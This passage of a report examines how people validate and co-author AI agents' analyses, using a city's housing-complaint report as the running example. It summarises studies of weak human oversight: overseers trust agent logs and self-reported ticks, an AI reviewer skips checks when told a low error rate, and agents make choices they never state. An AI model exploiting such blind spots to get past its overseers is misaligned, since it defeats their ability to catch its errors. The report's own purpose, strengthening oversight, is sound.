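A validator also needs to be able to reject work without having to correct it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The best predictor of success was attitude to AI, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. The analyst should therefore be able to reject a label with one click and a short reason, and leave the correction to someone else. A colleague who doubts the system may also be a better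 validator than one who is enthusiastic about it.

A deadline can leave the validator with a formal right to reject work but no practical way to use it. If the analyst receives the report the evening before the council meets, sending it back leaves the council without a report. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists' work in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. The city should schedule the review early enough for the agents to redo the work and the analyst to check it again.

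### How people checked a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

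In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary interface. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. These results exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

| Task | Wrong attempts | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The agent's log listed an item that never reached the cart |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
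| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the youth price when it couldn't find it |

The agent guessed the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, although the cart held only two. These are joint failures of the person and the agent, and the study does not compare them with people working alone. Still, participants failed to correct wrong results that they had every opportunity to inspect.

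People checked in very different ways. Many looked at the final answer instead of the record of steps, or opened the record only when the answer seemed odd. They found the record long and repetitive. Several had doubts but didn't follow them up. One participant saw that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial site, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that the agent had returned only five of six tuna recipes and called the list "probably good enough". The request was for "all" the recipes, but the participant had no written standard for judging whether five were enough.

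The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the record: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with linked citations, and a specification listing the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The reasons participants gave are more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

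For the last study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and links to the supporting text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
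| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary record. So the new interface helped people find errors faster, but not more of them, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

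The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. For the housing report, a tick beside "counts match" should come from software that recounts the labels, not from the agents that wrote the report.

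### Planted errors in EduPanel

Researchers can measure error detection more directly by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this method with a system of three AI agents that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on ten such qualities without help. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the system could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

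If a low agreement rating counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors. They also raised false alarms, giving low ratings to 10% of the system's correct scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for a gap of two points to 41% for three and 55% for four.

Noticing an error seldom led the experts to change their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the system's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that detecting an error does not imply revising a rating. But the experts had already recorded their own judgments, and someone who thinks the system is wrong has good reason to keep theirs. Only about one in six of the revisions made after a planted error moved towards the false score, probably because the experts had judged first.

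The housing analyst would be in a different position, because the agents' label stands unless somebody changes it. If the analyst notices a doubtful label and moves on, the label goes into the report. The review screen should therefore hold back any label the analyst marks as doubtful.

Experts can also miss errors. The system detected that a video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know the subject well enough to judge. A validator for the housing report should know how tenants describe damp, because skill at careful reading won't replace that knowledge.

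### The error rate after review

EduPanel's rates can illustrate what one reviewer might achieve with the housing labels, but they are not a forecast, because judging a teaching video differs from filing a complaint. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong and the analyst reviews them all.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Correct labels | 95 | 855 | 950 |
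| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

Of the 883 accepted labels, 28 are wrong, or about 3.2%. In general,

share wrong after review = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

where q is the share wrong before review, d the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct labels the reviewer flags. A full review has lowered the error rate from 5% to 3.2%, which would still fail a 2% standard.

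The flagged labels need a second look before anyone changes them, because only 22 of the 117 are wrong. If the city changed every flagged label, it would fix at most 22 and make 95 correct ones wrong. The report would then contain at least 123 wrong labels, more than twice as many as before the review.

Flags are a poor measure of quality for the same reason. The analyst flagged 11.7% of the labels, more than double the true error rate, while a second look confirmed errors in 2.2%, less than half the true rate. A random sample would give a better estimate if two people labeled it separately, before seeing the agents' choices, and then reconciled their labels.

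A second reviewer would help if the two missed different errors. If their misses were independent, they would together catch about 34 of the 50 wrong labels but raise about 180 false alarms. Real reviewers tend to struggle with the same hard cases, so the gain would be smaller. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found partial overlap among AI reviewers. Of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, the best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The experiment didn't count false alarms.

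People could also catch a smaller share of errors in an office. Dong and colleagues altered more than a quarter of the scores on screen, whereas only one housing label in 20 is wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so checking very accurate output can become more expensive as the output improves. Better agents would leave fewer errors in the report, but the analyst might catch a smaller share of them.

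### How much checking is worthwhile

How hard people check also depends on how many errors they expect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out for someone who checks an AI's draft, assuming that a draft contains at most one error that matters. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find it. Each extra minute of checking therefore finds less than the one before. Let q be the probability that the draft contains an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error the checker finds, and c the minutes that a missed error costs later. Checking pays only when q is above a threshold:

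q* = κ / (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q / q*). In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The checker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than a minute if 1% do.

In both cases, errors remain in 0.85% of the drafts. When the system improves, a sensible checker checks less, so the work gets faster but no more accurate until the error rate falls below the threshold. According to the model, making errors easier to find improves quality, while making the system more accurate may not. This is another reason to give the validator evidence they can check.

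Misplaced trust wastes a lot of time in this model. A checker who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% spends less than a minute on each draft and lets errors through in 8.5% of them. The checker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes once the later effects are counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would lose only about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers, not on people. The reviewer, a Claude model, checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings and could look up the original of each figure. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it missed no errors. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help.

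The AI reviewers also departed from the model, since nearly all of them looked up either every figure or none. They were following costs that Lijo had written into their instructions, so the experiment didn't directly measure human effort. The result is still a reason not to show the analyst a supplier's accuracy figure at the start. An error rate from the city's own blind sample would be a better guide.

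The threshold q* shows where the city should concentrate its checks. Suppose, using invented figures, that checking a label takes one minute and fixing a wrong one takes another. If a missed error takes up 30 minutes of staff time, checking saves time when more than about 3.4% of the labels are wrong. If the label hides a heating failure and missing it takes up 600 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.17%. Lijo also calculates that stopping the checks is justified only after about 3/q* cases have been checked without an error. For the heating labels that means about 1,800 cases, and the city has only 1,000 complaints in total.

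### Checkable claims and interpretations

Validation works best when there is something definite to compare the result with. The analyst can check a quotation against the original complaint and can check a count by recounting, but there is no similar check for a theme, because the same complaints could support several groupings. The analyst could therefore confirm every quotation under "repairs" without ever asking whether "repairs" was the right theme.

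The way the agents present their evidence makes people less likely to ask that question. The agents choose a theme first and then supply complaints that fit it, so every check succeeds. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research said, "We can only validate by the path they go through." Other participants could confirm individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly. AI reviewers also have trouble noticing omissions. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

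Schroeder and colleagues show that a series of plausible labels can change the overall findings. In the New York conversations, unaided people applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotations, while people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. The theme went from one of the rarest reasons for getting vaccinated to one of the more common ones, even though a person had reviewed each label and could have rejected it.

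Matching the source is also weak evidence that an interpretation is good. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had people and an AI judge rate one-sentence interpretations of interviews with mathematics teachers. The AI judge gave full marks for faithfulness to a sentence that stayed close to the topic of a teacher's remark, while the human raters gave it 2.2 out of 5 because it explained little. The AI judge also gave lower marks to interpretations that went beyond the literal words, even when people thought they captured what the speaker meant. An analyst who checks only whether the words match would make the same mistakes.

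A defender of validation can reply that these faults come from a narrow standard. The city could require the analyst to list the complaints that fit no theme, or to name another grouping and explain why the agents' version is better. The analyst could also read a random sample of raw complaints before seeing any themes and write down what they seem to be about. If the agents had overlooked a problem that appears in 3% of complaints, a sample of 100 would include at least one example about 95% of the time.

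The reply is partly right. Han and colleagues' human raters had a written standard and the full transcripts, but their individual ratings still agreed only modestly, at 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averages of three raters' scores were more reliable, at 0.74 to 0.78. A good standard, the raw material and several readers can therefore make judgments about themes more consistent, but using three readers takes about three times as much staff time.

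However, steadier ratings don't show which themes the report should have. Someone reading one complaint among 100 for the first time may not recognize it as a theme. If the analyst finds a better grouping, as a validator they can only reject the work and explain why. If the city asks the analyst to work out the new themes and rewrite the findings, the analyst becomes a co-author.

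## Working with a person as co-author of the analysis

An analyst who works out new themes and rewrites the findings does more than a validator, but the agents may still make most of the choices. The agents could propose the new themes, relabel the complaints and redraft the text while the analyst only tidies the wording. The city needs a way to tell whether the analyst contributes to the analysis or is only named as a co-author.

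### Four tests of co-authorship

| Test | How the city could check | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The person can change the question | Ask for a different question halfway through | The agents finish the old analysis anyway |
| The person can create and discard categories | Add a theme the agents didn't propose and delete one they did | The screen offers only the agents' list |
| The person can edit the shared work directly | Rewrite a finding, then have the agents revise the report | The agents overwrite the new text, or the person can only comment |
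| The person can explain the conclusions without the system | Close the system and have a colleague ask why the report has these themes | The answer is "that's how the agents grouped them" |

The software determines whether a person can change the question, the categories and the text, but their ability to explain the conclusions depends on how they used those permissions. An analyst who had every permission but accepted all the agents' themes would probably struggle to say what other themes were possible.

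The explanation test is the easiest to pass by memorization, because anyone can learn the agents' reasons from the draft. A colleague could instead ask which other grouping the analyst considered and why it was worse, or give the analyst a new complaint and ask where it belongs. These tests are a working definition that no study has validated, and they don't determine formal authorship under publishing rules.

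### Models that proposed and researchers who decided

In *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) record in unusual detail who decided what in a joint analysis. They wanted to use 45,000 messages from an AI platform for school staff to develop a codebook describing what educators use AI for. The models read the messages in groups of three: a request, the AI's reply and the educator's next message.

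The work began with 256 of these groups. A model labeled them freely, then two researchers independently reviewed every label and sorted them by hand. Next, the model labeled 9,352 groups and suggested which labels to merge. The researchers reviewed a sample of 1,000 outputs and decided on the mergers themselves. For example, they combined "create quiz" with "generate formative assessment" but kept "inquiry-based learning" separate from "project-based learning".

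For another 11,539 groups, the model had to choose from the codebook or answer "Other" and explain why. Reading all the "Other" answers led the researchers to add homeschooling and after-school programmes to the codebook, which then had 67 codes.

Three people with a background in education then applied it by hand to 2,560 new messages and found that it needed five more codes: culturally responsive teaching, foreign-language skills, classroom management, school and community events, and school district finance. Liu and colleagues conclude that careful human reading found gaps that the models had missed, even though the models had processed far more material.

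The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. The new messages covered a later period, and some of the uses behind the new codes had grown by then. The models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024, and nobody gave a newer model the same 2,560 messages to see what it would add. The prompts also asked mostly about teaching, so the models had few places to record a question about a school budget.

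The omission of one of the five codes may not have come from the models. Liu and colleagues describe a teacher who wanted culturally relevant activities for a fractions lesson with many Spanish-speaking pupils. The model labeled the request "creating culturally relevant activities", but the 67-code version had no code for culturally responsive teaching, and the people who later applied it found that only a broader code covered such messages. The idea therefore seems to have disappeared during the merging, when the researchers had the final say. A person who decides on categories needs to record what each merger removes.

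### A joint analysis of the housing complaints

The city could adapt this process for its 1,000 complaints. The table shows one way to divide the work between a researcher and the agents.

| Stage | Who proposes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the question | The researcher, after talking to caseworkers | The head of housing |
| 2. Read 200 random complaints | The researcher, without seeing any labels from the agents | The researcher, who writes a first list of problems |
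| 3. Label the same 200 complaints | The agents | The researcher, who compares the two lists and chooses the codes |
| 4. Write the codebook | The agents suggest mergers and unclear boundaries | The researcher, who records a reason for each merger |
| 5. Label the other 800 | The agents, with "other" as an option | The researcher, who reads every "other" and revises the codebook |
| 6. Form the themes | The researcher first, then the agents | The researcher |
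| 7. Test the codebook | A caseworker, who labels 100 complaints by hand | The researcher and the caseworker together |
| 8. Write the findings | The researcher drafts the claims; the agents look for counts, quotations and counterexamples | The researcher |

The researcher reads the complaints before seeing the model's labels because people who see the labels tend to adopt them, as Schroeder and colleagues found. Reading 200 complaints takes a little over three hours at a minute each. If only ten tenants raised a particular problem, a random sample of 200 complaints would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of theirs.

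Suppose the city starts with the question "What is wrong with the buildings?" For the first 200 complaints, the agents list "repairs", "noise" and "cleaning". The researcher also lists "reported before" and "nobody answered", and suggests asking instead, "What happens after a tenant reports a fault?" The head of housing agrees.

The new question needs information that the old codes didn't record, such as whether the tenant had complained before and how long they had waited. Rereading the complaints to find it would take a person 17 hours, which is a strong incentive to keep the old question. The agents can relabel the complaints much faster, so the researcher can change the question more easily.

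The better idea can also come from the agents. They might find that most heating complaints come from three housing blocks, which someone reading in random order could easily miss. The researcher would open those complaints, check the addresses and decide whether the pattern belongs in the report. A person can be a co-author without thinking of everything, as long as they can examine an idea before adopting it.

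In the seventh stage, the caseworker applies the codebook to complaints without seeing the agents' labels. Any problem that fits no code goes to the researcher, and the agents then search all 1,000 complaints for it. An analyst still validates the finished report, and this should be someone other than the researcher, because the researcher already believes in the themes.

### Themes that nobody changed

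People who are allowed to change the categories won't necessarily do so. In *DeTAILS*, Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) present a tool for thematic analysis that lets researchers edit the output at every stage. They tested it with 18 researchers, a third of whom had less than a year's experience and a third more than four years'. In a session of about two hours, each researcher brought research questions and analysed 30 discussions from a Reddit forum of their choice.

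The agreement scores below compare the system's proposals with the researchers' final versions. A score of 1 means the researchers kept the proposal unchanged.

| Stage | What the system proposes | What the researcher can do | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related concepts | Concepts drawn from the research questions and background papers | Select or reject them | 0.86 |
| Concept outline | A definition of each concept | Edit the list and definitions | 0.98 |
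| Initial coding | Codes and quotations for part of the data | Revise the codes | 0.90 |
| Remaining data | Labels based on the revised codebook | Edit labels or add codes | 0.97 |
| Reviewing codes | Groups of similar codes | Move codes; create, rename or delete groups | 0.90 |
| Themes | Broader groups | Move codes; create, merge or rename themes | 1.00 |

All 18 researchers left the proposed themes unchanged, although choosing themes is the most interpretive step in the table. The themes may have been good, since the researchers had already corrected the underlying codes. The researchers may also have been tired, because themes came near the end of a long session. We can't tell from the score which explanation is right, and nobody asked the researchers to form their own themes before seeing the system's.

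Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Reflexivity, a researcher's examination of their own assumptions, often turned into checking the AI's output. Participants had the powers of co-authors but spent much of their effort as validators. One participant disliked letting the AI start the coding and would have preferred to code a portion alone before it continued.

The tool's main advantage was speed. Participants finished in about 33 minutes, whereas manual analysis usually takes seven to eight hours, according to Sharma and colleagues. But the study had no manual comparison group, and one participant said she would probably spend a week checking the output before using it in a study. The time saved therefore depends on how much checking a real project needs.

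The design may also have discouraged late changes, because edits carry forward to later stages but not back to earlier ones. A researcher who rethinks a theme at the end has to return to the codes and rework them. Sharma and colleagues recommend letting changes travel in both directions, marking the AI's contributions, and letting researchers switch the AI off at any stage. If the city's software has such a switch, the researcher should keep the agents' suggestions off until there is a first set of themes to compare them with.

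### Agents that ask and agents that post

*CoWriter* tries to prevent this passivity by having its lead agent ask the person for goals, opinions and choices throughout the work. Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts of 750 to 1,000 words based on ten research papers, one with CoWriter and the other with an ordinary chat assistant beside a shared document. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

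Eleven students found CoWriter more engaging, and two preferred the ordinary assistant. Eleven were more willing to publish the CoWriter post under their own name, and one was more willing to publish the other post. The students responded to 235 of CoWriter's questions and suggestions and 109 of the ordinary assistant's. CoWriter made more of them, which explains part of the difference, but students also responded to a larger share (57% against 47%). Sessions averaged 62 minutes with CoWriter and 68 with the ordinary assistant.

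Independent readers tended to find the CoWriter posts more fluent and interesting. Storytelling and the use of personal experience were among the clearest advantages. But the task had told students to include their own experiences, which favored an agent that kept asking for them. A housing report would benefit more from questions about evidence, such as "Which complaints made you doubt this theme?"

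CoWriter also had a reviewing agent, a progress log and more precise citations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions. The students could edit the text at any time, even while the agent was working. But nobody asked them to defend their posts afterwards, and students can feel that a post is theirs even if the agent shaped its argument.

*Treadstone* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the agents more of the initiative. Five agents post findings about a dataset in a feed modelled on social media. People can post questions, reply to the agents or "like" a finding to get suggested follow-up questions. One agent looks for unexplored patterns and posts them without being asked.

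Twenty-four people explored one dataset with Treadstone and another with ChatGPT, spending 30 minutes on each. The datasets covered terrorist incidents and popular films. For exploring diverse ideas, participants rated Treadstone 4.38 out of 5 and ChatGPT 3.25. Eighteen said Treadstone supported exploration better and two chose ChatGPT, but 15 found ChatGPT easier to use and four chose Treadstone. These are participants' opinions, and the study didn't measure whether the findings were correct or more insightful.

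Lee and colleagues report that the person's role changed from operator to supervisor. One participant described becoming an "idea provider" while the agents handled the analysis. The researchers welcome this change because it leaves more time for interpretation, but they recognise that a system this easy to steer may encourage people to accept its conclusions without much thought. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring more effort to accept a conclusion than to redirect the agents.

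The same system can support quite different roles. In Treadstone, someone who only likes posts and picks from the suggested questions is a feedback source, while someone who asks new questions, analyses the data elsewhere and posts a chart that contradicts the agents is much closer to a co-author. Treadstone deliberately has no tools for people to analyse data, so they have to make the extra effort to use another program.

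The term "collaboration" can also refer to validation, as in Wang and colleagues' system CentaurTA, where an expert confirms drafted feedback.

### Who should decide what the complaints mean

Liu and colleagues hold that people should keep authority over the categories, and call this the "least negotiable" feature of their method. Each category in their codebook went through discussion, written notes and agreement among researchers, so someone can explain how it came to be included. They also point out that a model's training influences the labels it proposes. A researcher who sorts those labels is therefore interpreting material the model has already interpreted.

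In reflexive thematic analysis, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, the researcher's own perspective is part of the analysis, and agreement between coders is not a goal. The method doesn't assume that there is one correct set of themes, so showing that a model chose the same themes as an expert would not justify replacing the researcher. Liu and colleagues also cite a warning by Friedman and colleagues that AI assistance could make a researcher's engagement with the material superficial.

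People who want agents to do more of the work can cite *A Multi-Agent Large Language Model Framework for Automated Qualitative Analysis* (Xu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a system called CoTI to analyze interviews with 12 heart failure patients about their medication, then compared its output with a senior investigator's. CoTI's themes were often closer to the senior investigator's than those of four junior investigators who worked without it.

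CoTI's analysis still only partly matched the senior investigator's. It found 63% of the passages the investigator had selected, and about 55% of its own selections matched. On a scale of similarity in meaning where 1 is identical, its themes scored 0.43 and its final codebook scored 0.62. Both codebooks covered side effects, cost and the number of medicines, but only the investigator's had a code for logistical problems, and only CoTI's had one for patients' desire for a simpler regimen. A single run of the underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, without CoTI's refined instructions or repeated passes, also scored 0.43 on themes.

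Working with people gave CoTI only marginal gains. The junior investigators' feedback helped it find slightly more of the senior investigator's passages in many interviews, but generally also made it select more passages that didn't match. For themes, Xu and colleagues name four interviews in which feedback increased the similarity and three in which the similarity fell. The feedback tended to improve results where CoTI had done only moderately well and worsen them where it had done best.

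Xu and colleagues suspect that the juniors relied too heavily on the system, because they gave it high ratings for accuracy and trust. That is possible, but the ratings don't show how carefully the juniors read. The juniors may also have lacked the same specialist knowledge that the model lacked. Nobody tested CoTI with a senior investigator's feedback.

The result is harder to interpret because the scoring used one person's analysis as the standard. A junior who found something important that the senior investigator had missed would score lower for it. One junior identified 47 themes to CoTI's 41 and said that CoTI had missed themes in every interview. That junior scored slightly lower than CoTI (0.41 against 0.45), but the score can't be used to tell whether the extra themes were mistakes or real findings.

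The juniors were not co-authors either, because they couldn't rewrite a theme themselves. If they disliked CoTI's output, they could run it again or write feedback, and when they were content they clicked "I'm Satisfied". The experiment therefore shows that feedback from four less experienced people added little, but it didn't test what a person could contribute by shaping the question and categories from the start.

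Newer models would probably match the expert better than GPT-4o-mini did, but an agent that reproduced the senior investigator's codebook exactly would also reproduce its omissions. The hospital would still have to decide whether that codebook answered its question, just as the city has to decide whether it wants to know about buildings or about what happens after a report.

The case for human authority has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show that people will decide well. The researchers in Liu and colleagues' study had full authority and still seem to have merged away a category that they later needed. People also disagree with each other. When the study's three coders labeled the same 289 messages, the overlap between two coders' labels averaged 0.52, where 1 means identical choices. If the housing agents propose a theme for discrimination and the researcher deletes it out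 of habit, human authority has made the report worse.

The argument is strongest for decisions that someone must later defend. If the head of housing is to justify the themes to the council, a person must understand them and have chosen to adopt them, even if an agent thought of them first. Otherwise, no one is responsible for the judgment behind the report. The argument is much weaker for individual labels, because the agents can file a thousand complaints under agreed themes if a sample shows that they do it accurately.

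The city should therefore have someone who knows housing complaints well choose the themes, and require that person to give a written reason for rejecting any of the agents' proposals. The CoTI results suggest, on very little evidence, that an inexperienced researcher could do more harm than good by overruling the agents.

### Small decisions that shape the result

Co-authorship can fail even when the researcher chooses every theme, because the agents also make choices that look like technical details. In an invented example, 300 complaints mention a slow repair and 220 mention a landlord who doesn't answer. Each count includes the 150 complaints that mention both problems and describe the repair first.

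| Rule | Slow repairs | Landlord doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint can have several themes | 300 | 220 |
| Each complaint gets one theme, based on the first problem it mentions | 300 | 70 |
| As above, and themes with fewer than 80 complaints go under "other" | 300 | Not listed |

All three reports would use the researcher's themes, and their counts would be correct under their own rules. But a problem that 220 tenants reported no longer appears in the last one. The researcher might never learn of either rule, because "one theme each" and "combine small themes" sound like ways to keep a table tidy.

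Existing tools and workflows contain rules like these. In DeTAILS, each code can belong to only one theme. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, a 2026 study of human-robot interaction, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyse material from 31 participants. Because output quality can fall when a model reads too much at once, the researchers split the first two phases into four batches, then pooled the codes and had the model combine those that seemed redundant. This was a reasonable technical solution, but two slightly different experiences in separate batches could end up under one code without anyone comparing the original words.

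*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a method for measuring such contributions. CoTrace divides a goal into a desired outcome and a set of requirements that someone could check separately. For the city, the outcome might be a report on complaints, and "give each complaint one theme" would be a requirement. A language model reads the conversation and identifies who introduced or changed each requirement and which earlier remarks influenced it.

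A person's or agent's contribution to one requirement is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

Here p is the person or agent, r is the requirement and ρ is a role, such as shaping the goal or carrying it out. The sum covers every action a that p took in that role, and I(a → r) is the influence of a on r. If the researcher asks for "a simpler table" and the agent responds by introducing the rule of one theme each, the agent contributes directly and the researcher indirectly.

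Kim and colleagues analyzed 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models accounted for only 11% to 26% of the shaping of goals. They rarely set the overall direction, but their share grew as the goals became more specific and was much larger for individual requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

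Autonomous agents appeared to shape goals less than chat assistants did. In data analysis, for instance, agents introduced about 6% of the requirements and chat assistants introduced 47%. But CoTrace identifies requirements that appear in the conversation. The agents in a related simulation sent messages mostly to report what they had already done, so they could have followed a rule without stating it. A low percentage may mean an agent made few choices or mentioned few of them.

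Vague instructions leave more decisions to the assistant. In simulated sessions, the assistant introduced about 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only loose directions. The number of requirements was almost unrelated to output quality, so the assistant's extra decisions were not necessarily bad. The city's difficulty is that someone has to explain them. An instruction such as "Summarise the main problems" leaves the agents to decide what counts as a problem, how large it must be and whether one complaint can contain two.

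### Tracing who contributed what

People don't always judge their own contribution accurately. Kim and colleagues had ten people plan a trip with an AI assistant and rate each side's contribution on a five-point scale, then rate it again after seeing the CoTrace analysis. Nine said the analysis helped them notice something they had missed. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

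People's estimates of how much of the work they had carried out themselves changed the most, falling by 1.8 points. Individual ratings of the assistant's influence on the goals changed by an average of 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell, and the mean fell slightly. The study therefore doesn't show that people generally underestimate how much AI shapes their goals. Participants may also have adjusted their answers to fit the numbers on the screen, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

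People can also claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that they own it. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Draxler and colleagues on this "AI ghostwriter effect". Asking the housing researcher "Did you write this?" may therefore reveal little about who worked out the findings.

One remedy is a visible history of the work. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) describes an early tool that stored a writer's exchanges with an AI and showed the AI's influence through highlighted text and a timeline. Writers valued seeing that influence. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2026) extends the idea to readers. Its interactive marks, modelled on the traces that writing leaves on physical materials, are meant to help readers see where people put their effort and what the AI did. Georgia Tech, where part of the team works, quotes one person who realised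 that "small AI choices can subtly reshape what I'm trying to say".

Such marks can show only what the software recorded. If the researcher got the idea for a theme from another chatbot and typed it in by hand, the theme would look like the researcher's own. Kim and colleagues give a similar example of a student who types every word of an essay whose central argument came from an AI.

People can judge the same work differently even when they have a good record of how it was done. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to assess coursework using the conversations behind it. The students saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a piece of work 0 and the other kept its original score of 100. The city should decide beforehand what it expects of a co-author, or two managers could read the same history and disagree about whether the researcher did the job.

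For a report on 1,000 complaints, a simple decision log may be enough. It would record who proposed each theme, what the alternatives were, who chose it and why. The agents' rules need entries too, including how many themes a complaint can have and when small themes are combined. Before writing the findings, the researcher could change one rule at a time and have the agents count again. If allowing two themes per complaint raises the count for "landlord doesn't answer" from 70 complaints to 220, the researcher should choose that rule personally and explain it in the report.

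## Checking that the role is still being performed

Suppose the city repeats the housing report every quarter. For the first report, the researcher reads 200 complaints without seeing the agents' labels and chooses the themes. For the second, the agents reuse the codebook and the researcher edits their draft. By the fourth, the agents also report on parking and waste, and the researcher has one afternoon to approve all three reports. The researcher has gone from co-author to validator to mostly clicking "approve", without anyone deciding to change the role.

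Any of the four roles can come to exist in name only like this. The agents produce more, the person pays less attention to each item, and the person's unused skills begin to fade.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong. Handling an unusual fault takes more skill than normal running, but the operator has spent months watching a machine do the work.

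When people only monitor a system, their attention fails first. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators who only watch also lose track of what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn the plant's current state. Researchers now use the term "situation awareness" for perceiving and understanding what is happening in a system.

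Skill fades more slowly, but it is harder to restore. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop skills only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

An officer who is tired on Tuesday afternoon may be fine on Wednesday morning. After two weeks' leave, the same officer needs time to read what the agents have changed. A researcher who hasn't sorted complaints by hand for a year may need weeks of practice rather than a break.

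Bainbridge also called the monitor's job "an impossible task". The computer makes the decisions because it is supposed to make them better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether they are right. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### How agents may weaken their overseers

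Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents. They first argue that someone has to follow an agent's work as it happens, because agents can take irreversible actions, developers can't test every sequence of steps in advance, and a finished output may not reveal what went wrong along the way.

The person supervising the agents is usually also the user, who has to approve actions, follow the plan and judge the results while pursuing a goal. The agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. The more they delegate, the less they practise the judgment that supervision requires. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that people will be least prepared for the rare cases in which they are needed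 most.

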